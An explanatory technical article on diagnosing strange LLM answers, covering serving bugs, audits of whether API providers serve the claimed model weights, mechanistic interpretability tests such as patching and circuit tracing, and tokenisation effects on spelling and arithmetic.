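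OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes ChatGPT's nonsensical answers to a bug introduced by an update meant to improve the user experience. The bug made kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, give wrong results on certain GPU configurations. In OpenAI's simplified account, the model then chose "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. Token numbers are arbitrary, so a slightly wrong one can stand for an unrelated word.

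xAI's chatbot Grok had a similar episode in August 2026. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report about a user who asked for a PDF and got a reply that began "match it without your and they two for planets". Users told TechCrunch that they first noticed the problem on the morning of Wednesday 19 August, in a version called Grok Lite. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports that answers often began sensibly and then became incoherent, that the mobile apps seemed unaffected, and that the complaints had stopped by Friday.

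xAI published no technical explanation, according to TecnoAndroid. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) adds only that the company said its services remained operational. The phrase "rare temporary generation glitch" came from the chatbot's own account on X, and a language model has no special knowledge of what its servers are doing.

A failure that starts suddenly, affects one route and ends within days is unlikely to come from training, unless xAI replaced the model and then changed it back. Reloading the page or starting a new chat fixed the problem for most people, so the cause could be a faulty server that the new chat didn't use or a damaged transcript that it didn't include. Outsiders can't tell which without xAI's records. A bad system prompt is less likely because altering the prompt usually changes what a model talks about but not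 its grammar, although *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X.

### Comparing a copy with the original

Developers can diagnose faults more exactly when a model's weights are open, because they can examine each part of the software that runs it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test uses 4,000 requests to check whether a model calls tools, such as web search, correctly. Through Moonshot's own API, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. The same model running on vLLM made 218 valid calls. Anyone who had tested only the vLLM copy could have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools.

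The engineer who investigated built the prompt text outside vLLM, using the function that comes with Kimi's tokeniser, and then passed the finished text to the server. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the server's arithmetic had not changed, so the fault had to be in how vLLM assembled the prompt. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without it the model continued the user's text. For security reasons, vLLM gives a model's function only the settings that the function lists by name, and Kimi's function did not list the one that adds the marker.

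Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a data structure, and the code for that structure ended up in the prompt. vLLM also discarded some tool calls because the model labelled them "search:2" instead of using Kimi's full format. After Moonshot corrected the files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

More than 300 calls still failed the check, and some of them were for tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents such calls by blocking the tokens that would produce them. The weakness is therefore in the weights, and this blocking hides it. A reference copy run without the blocking will look worse than the official API even if everything works.

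Wrong settings can also cause false alarms. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users sent to Moonshot came from the wrong temperature or top-p. The company made its API enforce the right values when the model reasons before answering, but it still found widespread differences between other providers and its own service. It now publishes a set of checks, including a mathematics test with very long answers, meant to expose caching and low-precision errors that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

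A downloaded reference copy can itself be faulty. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) deals with non-functional copies in public model collections, particularly quantised copies, which store the weights at low precision. Before using a copy to judge a provider, a tester should confirm that it reproduces the developer's published scores.

### Does a provider serve the published weights?

Customers usually see only a model's name, which is not enough to identify the service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts of the same open-weight model differ in context length, safety filters and numerical precision, among other things. Providers introduce some of these differences deliberately to save money, and may not announce them.

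Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends about 25 prompts, ten times each, to a reference copy and to the provider. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which the two texts have the same character. It then computes a distance:

distance = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

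Suppose two reference answers match at 10% of positions on average, two of the provider's answers match at 12%, and a reference answer and a provider answer match at 9%. The distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.04. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To see whether 0.04 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

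In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as low-precision weights or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models from Meta. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its copy of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

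Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as did Azure's and Deepinfra's. The paper discloses his connection to Together AI, and its code and data are public, so others can repeat the audit. Failing the audit does not mean an endpoint is worse, since the distance it measured was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming problems.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later measured how often Gao and colleagues' test is wrong by setting up endpoints whose true model they knew. The test missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest endpoints. A fingerprinting method, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to specially chosen questions, missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%.

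Zhang and colleagues then examined 24 endpoints from three resellers that do not disclose where their answers come from. Eleven failed the fingerprint check. At one reseller, "GPT-4o-mini" looked more like the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly through each of them, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. A different setting or an altered prompt could explain that gap, as could a swapped model, and Zhang and colleagues say that a difference in behaviour does not identify its cause. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, likewise found that changing the configuration can make an unchanged model fail this kind of test.

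A dishonest provider can evade the tests by recognising unusual test questions and sending them to the real model, or by answering only part of the traffic with a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to counter both tricks.

Chauvin and colleagues use a much cheaper method to detect changes over time. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. Rounding effects from batching make these values fluctuate slightly, so the method compares averages over several requests. In their tests on small models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter return log probabilities.

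Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months. At Fireworks, one of the hosting companies, they detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints. They did not try to distinguish a new model from a new system prompt or new server software, so an investigator can use a shift in the log probabilities to date a likely change but not to identify its cause.

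## Testing whether a proposed cause inside the model is the real one

Once the checks for faults point to the model itself, the next step is to propose a part that might be responsible, such as one layer or a few attention heads, and test whether it is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of a network compute, use four main kinds of test. The stronger ones need more access to the model.

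### Changing one thing in the input

The easiest test needs only the model's answers. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in the suspected factor and counts how often each one produces the behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model continues with "Paris" and "Rome".

A reliable difference in behaviour between two prompts shows that the behaviour depends on something that changed between them, but not where in the model the difference arises. More may also have changed than the tester intended. Swapping "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum", for example, replaces two words with one, which can change the number of tokens and shift the position of everything that follows. Even a harmless-looking addition can affect the result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small 18-layer research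 model did two-digit sums much better when the prompt began with "calc:". Using many pairs of prompts with different wording makes it less likely that one accidental difference explains the result.

### Reading the intermediate layers

A language model normally turns only its last vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to the vectors from earlier layers, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the calculation as:

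logitsₗ = W h₍ₗ₎, followed by pₗ = softmax(logitsₗ)

Here h₍ₗ₎ is the vector after layer l, W is the model's output table, which has one row per token, and pₗ is the resulting set of probabilities. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 entries and the table has 50,257 rows.

Suppose a tiny model has vectors of two numbers and only three tokens, whose rows are (1, 0) for "Rome", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0.5, 0.5) for "London". Halfway through the model, the vector for "The Eiffel Tower is in" is (2, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 1.5, so the lens gives Rome about 51%, Paris 19% and London 31%. The later layers add (−1, 2), which makes the vector (1, 3). The scores become 1, 3 and 2, and Paris leads with 67%.

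Real models show a similar progression. When nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the guess at earlier layers after "an aut" was "oreceptor", and later layers corrected it to "oregressive". The logit lens works partly because residual connections tend to keep the vectors in a form that the output table can decode.

If the lens shows "Paris" at layer 20, the vector at that layer contains information that favours "Paris", but later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that lenses in general reveal correlations, not causes.

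A token's absence from the logit lens is even weaker evidence than its presence, because the model may hold the information in a form the lens can't read. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens showed the word only in the last layers, although the model must have kept some trace of it to copy it. A network could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then show nonsense throughout. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

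The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small adjustment for each layer to bring the prediction read there as close as possible to the model's final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this can hide the intermediate steps, because the adjustment learns to produce the final answer early. The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can be used to explain closed ones, repeated part of its analysis with a tuned lens on 100 questions and found no sign of a significant change, though it trained each lens only once.

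### Removing or replacing a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with a substitute, since the later layers still need some input. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three substitutes: zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, and its output on a different prompt (resampling). If the behaviour disappears, the model needed the component to produce it, at least with that substitute. But the ablation may also have damaged the model in general, so the tester should check that unrelated abilities survive.

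Activation patching replaces a component's output instead of removing it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. With the two landmark prompts it takes three runs:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the internal vectors.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in" and record the normal answer.
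3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position paste in the saved vector from the first run.

If copying a vector from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that vector carries enough of the difference between the runs to change the output. The usual measure is a difference between logits. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. If the patched run gives 2, the patch moved the difference by 6 out of a possible 8, or 75%. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is.

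A patch can succeed without showing where the model retrieved the answer. For example, patching the final layer at the final position always produces "Paris", because that vector already contains the answer. Other successes depend on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of altering the prompt can lead to different conclusions, and that some alterations seem to push models into behaviour they would not normally show. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests a checklist for reviewing such results, which includes confirming that the altered prompt changes the behaviour before any patching, repeating the experiment with other metrics and prompts, and looking for redundant components.

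Researchers also test whole circuits, which are sets of components and connections thought to produce a behaviour. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the output still matches the full model's. *MechRL* (2026) adds two controls. Removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, and a random set of connections of the same size should be less faithful than the circuit.

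Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can receive the higher faithfulness score. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated search programs had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the program, the circuit with the higher score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. The replacement signals seem to be partly responsible, since they give the remaining components inputs unlike those in normal use. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 of the persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. The error rate also depended on the type of replacement. On a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the worse of two deliberately edited circuits scored higher in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros.

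### Building a model that differs in one part

The most direct test of an architectural explanation is to use the same data to train two versions of a model that differ only in the suspected part, such as the positional encoding. If only one version shows the behaviour across several pairs trained from different random starting weights, the part caused the difference in those models.

Training a second model with the suspected part changed is expensive, so researchers usually run this test on small models, and a larger model may behave differently. Changing one part can also change others. For example, a new tokeniser changes the number of tokens in each text and usually the size of the embedding table, so either change could explain a difference between the two models. Some claims about architecture can be tested without training. If an untrained network shows position bias, for instance,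 it cannot have learned that bias from data.

Researchers can also check the other tests on small models built so that their internal computation is known. Geng and colleagues did this with ten tasks from the InterpBench collection. In some comparisons, a circuit with deliberately wrong parts got a higher faithfulness score than the known circuit, although it reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour.

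### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. As the company's own researchers, they had access to its internals. Their method, circuit tracing, has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts. It has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6.
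2. For a single prompt, keep the attention weights from the real model and add correction terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the minor ones. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or activate the features in the real model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

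For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed separate routes running in parallel. One works with rough sizes: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another works only with last digits: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, and the model combines the routes to give that answer. (Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the same example, separate out a third route of medium precision.)

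The last-digit route passes through features that work like entries in an addition table, each for one pair of digits. Ameisen and colleagues derive the need for this step from how the model computes. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a feature has two inputs, one that depends only on the first number and one that depends only on the second. Its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 then equals its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4, because both sides add the same four inputs. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

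Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph in the real model by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. They caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit route mostly intact.

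The same addition-table feature also works outside arithmetic prompts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

The evidence for separate routes is strong, because the researchers could disturb the last digit without changing the tens digit. The finer detail of the graph is less certain. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered whole groups of features at the layer where the effect was largest, which is a lenient test. In Haiku, the substitute's average reconstruction error was still 21.7%. The method also leaves out how the model computes its attention patterns. When the model picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it identified the right one. Lindsey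 and colleagues say they gain satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are the successes.

### The model's own explanation

After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked it how it had got there. It described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The attribution graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before and did not show that method.

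Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add using whatever internal method training produces. Neither process compares the explanation with the computation.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not evidence of the mechanism behind it. If someone asks a chatbot why it insisted that a seahorse emoji exists, the reply will resemble the usual explanations for such a mistake. It may be right, but it needs the same tests as any other hypothesis. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the text becomes part of the input. Even so, according to Lindsey and colleagues, this reasoning often misrepresents what the model does internally.

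### When other components compensate

A behaviour can survive the ablation of the component that normally produces it, because other parts of the model take over. Researchers call attention heads that do this backup heads. Ameisen and colleagues think it is too strict to require that a cause be necessary, since several mechanisms often contribute to one answer in parallel, as they do when a model adds numbers.

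Removing one component may not change the answer if other components compensate for it. To reduce this problem, the tester can remove the suspected components together, or use patching, which can show that a component is able to change the answer even if the model can give the same answer without it. Since the layers' outputs add up, the tester can also estimate how much each component contributes to a logit in an undisturbed run. None of these methods rules out compensation completely, because even twenty components can be removed in more than a million combinations, too many to test in practice.

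### More than one explanation can fit

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

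The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. Each of these had on average about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 in all. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 possible locations.

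One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people change it. Another is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it account for the parts of the model it leaves out and pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues discuss both, and doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough. In their experiments, networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, but larger networks had many more. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks this small may tell us little about language models, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

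If suppressing certain features changes the last digit of a model's answer, those features affect that digit, even if many complete accounts of the network are possible. The experiment does not establish the stronger claim that the model uses a particular algorithm.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) finds a similar problem in GPT-2 small, a real but small language model. Mahale searched for the circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name, repeating the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. He then reduced each resulting circuit to a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations that gave a circuit, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in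 the late layers.

Differences in circuit size account for much but not all of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement rate was still 27.1%. The circuits were not arbitrary, since they were more stable than random circuits of the same size. The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. Its results are still a good reason to repeat a search with different settings before believing what it finds.

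*Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the set of examples used to find it. The guarantee does not cover the choice of metric, which had the largest effect on Mahale's statements. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

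### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders cannot read or alter the internal vectors of a closed model, so most of these experiments use open ones. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* covers models of up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. A large commercial model with different training may produce the same odd answer through a different internal mechanism.

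Some mechanisms recur across models. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in their 18-layer model and in Haiku, though Anthropic trained both. They also report broad agreement with other groups, who found that language models add by combining several approximate rules.

Outsiders can best check an explanation by using an open model to predict how the closed model will respond to particular inputs, then testing that prediction. For instance, if experiments on an open model suggest that the causal mask makes it miss a detail in a long report, a developer can use an ordinary API to put the question before the report in the closed model's prompt and see whether the error becomes less common. If the prediction fails, the explanation probably doesn't transfer to the closed model. If it succeeds, the explanation becomes more likely, though a different mechanism could produce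 the same result.

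## Mistakes with letters, spelling and numbers

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation, that they are built to process tokens instead of letters, is partly right. Knowing how a tokeniser splits words helps in judging how far this explanation holds.

### Building a vocabulary by hand

Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often. For example, a text of twelve words might contain "berry" five times, then "raw" four times, "stop" twice and "step" once. Its ten different letters become entries 0 to 9 of the vocabulary. In this example, ties go to the pair that comes first in the text.

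1. The pair "b" and "e" occurs five times. So do three other pairs in "berry", but this one comes first, so "be" becomes entry 10.
2. "be" and "r" now occur together five times, which gives "ber" (11). The same step twice more gives "berr" (12) and "berry" (13).
3. The commonest pairs left are in "raw", with four occurrences each. They give "ra" (14) and then "raw" (15).
4. "s" and "t" occur together three times, which gives "st" (16).

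The joining stops here, with the text's 49 letters now taking 18 tokens. The tokeniser splits a new word by applying the same joins in the same order. "Strawberry" never occurred in the text, but it becomes "st", "raw" and "berry", which the model receives as 16, 15, 13. One r is in entry 15 and two are in entry 13, but the numbers don't show this.

Real tokenisers do this starting from the 256 possible bytes (the units in which computers store text; an English letter takes one byte) and continue to about 100,000 entries for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokeniser happens to cut "strawberry" into the same three pieces when the word begins a line. With a space in front, the whole word is one token.

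Token numbers don't reflect similarities in spelling. In GPT-4o, "book" is 3092 and "cook" is 171691 (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *StochasTok*). Capital letters can also change how a word is split into tokens. GPT-4 splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", but "ENCODINGS" into "EN", "COD" and "INGS" (Haslett, 2025, *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*).

Even so, models learn a good deal about spelling, sometimes abruptly. Haslett cites several studies in which models identified the letters inside tokens far better than chance. Because of the tokeniser, a model has to learn the spelling of each token as a fact, as it learns that Paris is in France.

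### Do token boundaries predict the errors?

If tokens cause miscounting, the errors should depend on how the tokeniser cuts each word. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, taken from a general text collection and balanced by length. They asked seven models, at temperature zero, how often a letter appears in a string, how many different characters the string has, and where a given letter first and last appears. All seven models have public tokenisers, so the researchers could see where each string was cut.

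Counting a given letter, as in the strawberry question, was the easiest of the four tasks. The models answered correctly 77.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. The average was 48.0% for counting the different characters, 43.6% for finding a letter's first position and 32.4% for finding its last. Larger models did not always do better, since Mistral 7B counted letters more accurately than Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times as large.

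Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of each word. A correlation of −1 or 1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is no relationship. A negative value means the model made more mistakes as the property increased.

| Property | Counting a letter, average of models | Counting a letter, GPT-4o | First position, average of models | First position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
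| The correct answer itself | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Length of the token that holds the letter | – | – | −0.23 | −0.25 |

The number of tokens hardly matters for counting letters. The best predictor is how many times the letter appears, and the models tended to undercount. Even the correlation of −0.34 for GPT-4o accounts for only about 12% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

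On the two position tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o made more mistakes when the letter was inside a long token, and token length predicted its errors better than any other property. This fits the token explanation, since a long token represents more letters with one number. But token length is not the strongest predictor when all seven models are averaged, and it predicts almost nothing for Mistral 7B.

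This doesn't rule out the tokeniser as a cause of miscounting. Every word in CharBench reaches the model as tokens, so the test compares ways of splitting words and can't measure a difficulty they all cause. If a model has to learn the spelling of each token separately, its errors will depend on how well it learned the particular tokens in a word, and the number of tokens is a poor guide to that. Uzan and Pinter also correlated errors with one property at a time, although long words tend to contain long tokens. Their results do rule out the popular explanation that a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the word is split into three tokens rather than one or two.

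### Changing the tokens during training

Sims and colleagues trained models that differed only in how the tokeniser treated the training text. Their method, StochasTok, tokenises the text normally, then repeatedly picks a token at random and, if possible, splits it into two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. It makes one attempt for every ten tokens. Over a long training run, "example" appears sometimes as one token, sometimes as "exam" and "ple", and sometimes in smaller pieces.

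They trained a model of 50 million parameters in this way and another with ordinary tokenisation. They then fine-tuned both, training them briefly on word puzzles such as which of four words has the most n's, which contains "ec" and which is the longest. Both models used the ordinary tokeniser for the fine-tuning and the test. The StochasTok model quickly became nearly perfect at the puzzles, while the other never reached a high accuracy. The two did about equally well on standard tests of language understanding.

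A model can also acquire the skill after its original training. The researchers trained the finished GPT-2 for another 7,000 steps on text split randomly into tokens, and it then learned the puzzles much better. The same number of extra steps on normally tokenised text made no difference, so extra training alone did not cause the gain.

This is good evidence that tokenisation contributes to the trouble with letters, at least in small models. The largest model that Sims and colleagues trained from scratch had 275 million parameters, and their puzzles offered a choice of four words instead of asking for a count. The experiment also shows that the training text determines whether a model learns the letters that the tokeniser hides, which the usual explanation leaves out. Both models saw exactly the same tokens at test time, but only one could do the task.

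### Counting characters without seeing them

A large commercial model offers a stronger counterexample to the idea that a model can't count what isn't explicit in its input. Many documents, such as old emails and computer code, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue one correctly, a model must track how many characters the current line already has, though its tokens aren't labelled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

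They pieced together the following procedure:

1. Each token's embedding contains information about how many characters the token has.
2. In the first two layers, several attention heads look back towards the last line break. Together they estimate the count as roughly the number of tokens times four, then correct it for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
3. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines and signal how much room is left.
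4. Later layers compare the room left with the length of the word that the model is about to write. If the word doesn't fit, the model predicts a line break.

In one prompt, a line limited to about 50 characters ends with "also called". If the sentence is about tin, Haiku writes "tin" on the same line, but if it is about aluminium, the word is too long to fit and Haiku starts a new line.

The evidence includes interventions as well as readings. Gurnee and colleagues found that six directions in the model's internal vectors hold most of the information about the count. Erasing these directions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count with that of a longer or shorter line, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which erasing the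 count's directions did little harm at first and more as the lines grew wider.

Inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminium prompt also disrupted the prediction, even though the line stayed the same length. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where counting may have to restart, and the attention heads that normally focus on the last line break attended to the "@@". Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect came mainly from code.

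A model that reads tokens can keep a running count of characters. The count is approximate (a typical error was about five characters when the researchers read it out after the first layer), but it is accurate enough for the task. The same kind of model probably miscounts the r's in a word partly because line breaks are much more common in training text than questions about letters. The tasks also differ in what the model must remember about each token. Tracking line length requires only the token's length, whereas counting any letter on request requires the number of a's, b's, c's and so on. Gurnee and colleagues did not study letter counting, so this comparison is an inference.

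### Long numbers

Numbers go through the same tokeniser, and where it cuts them has had a large and well-documented effect. GPT-3 used plain byte-pair encoding, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), Google's PaLM, the first two Llama generations and Mistral used one token per digit. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every string of one, two or three digits its own token and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left.

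People group digits from the right, which keeps thousands under thousands. Commas force the tokeniser to do the same:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right, using commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

In the left-hand column, the token "830" covers the millions, hundred thousands and ten thousands, but the first token of the sum, "118", starts one place higher, so the model has to combine digits across the boundaries of its input tokens to write it.

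Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 ninety additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, after showing it eight solved examples. It got 75.6% right when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when they did. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. Writing 8#302#080 worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas in real text doesn't seem to explain the gain. Placing the same separators by counting from the left instead of the right didn't help and often lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come from the extra tokens giving the model more steps in which to compute.

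When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about as well without commas as with them. When the sum was longer, as in the table, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. A model guessing from similar sums in its training data would be unlikely to fail so consistently at the same digit.

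The model could get round the problem by repeating the question with commas before answering. When the examples showed it how to do this, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less.

These results come from 2023 models and are now dated. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had already narrowed the gap considerably, although GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be smaller, widened it again. Later models still use three-digit tokens. In GPT-4o, "2", "20", "200" and "201" have the unrelated token IDs 17, 455, 1179 and 667, and gpt-oss also encodes "2" as 17. Meta moved towards OpenAI's scheme with Llama 3, which appears to extend GPT-4's vocabulary.

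The biggest change is that newer models can write out their working before they answer. The model gpt-oss-120b got its high AIME score with three-digit tokens and no tools. AIME answers are all whole numbers below 1,000, so the contest doesn't test adding nine-digit numbers in one step, but the score does show that a model with three-digit tokens can do a lot of correct arithmetic in its working.

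Training can also make a model less sensitive to how its input is split into tokens. In Sims and colleagues' experiments on adding multi-digit numbers, a small model trained on numbers split into single digits was nearly perfect when the question was split the same way, but got almost nothing right when the same question was split into larger tokens. The model trained with random splits was nearly perfect however the question was split.

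### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

Several chatbots have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Tokens could explain the mistake, because in OpenAI's scheme the two numbers differ only in their last token, "11" in one and "9" in the other, and 11 is larger than 9. The mistake could also come from other meanings of "9.11" and "9.9", since 9.11 comes after 9.9 in dates, Bible verses and software versions.

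Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting models, found evidence for the second account in 2024. In a Llama 3.1 model that made this mistake with 9.8 and 9.11, it found active neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) associated with the attacks of 11 September and with Bible verses. Suppressing such neurons made the correct answer more likely. An intervention like this can support a causal claim, whereas the token explanation usually rests only on its plausibility. The result doesn't rule out the token explanation, because a model may make a mistake for two reasons at once, and it concerns only one fairly small model.

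A user can test this without access to the neurons by asking many times whether 247.11 or 247.9 is larger. The tokens after the decimal point are the same as before, but there is no month 247 and no book of the Bible has that many chapters. If the errors continue at the same rate, dates and verses can't be the main cause, and if they nearly disappear, the tokens can't be. Writing 9.90 instead of 9.9 is a popular fix but a poor test. It changes the last token to "90" and also makes the number look less like a date or a verse, so both explanations predict that it will help.

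### Chinese characters and unequal token counts

An English letter takes one byte, while a Chinese character typically takes three. If a character has no entry of its own in the vocabulary, the model receives it as two or three fragments of bytes that are unreadable on their own. Haslett found that GPT-4 splits 89% of 4,895 characters from a lexical database, Llama 3 splits 64% and GPT-4o splits 57%.

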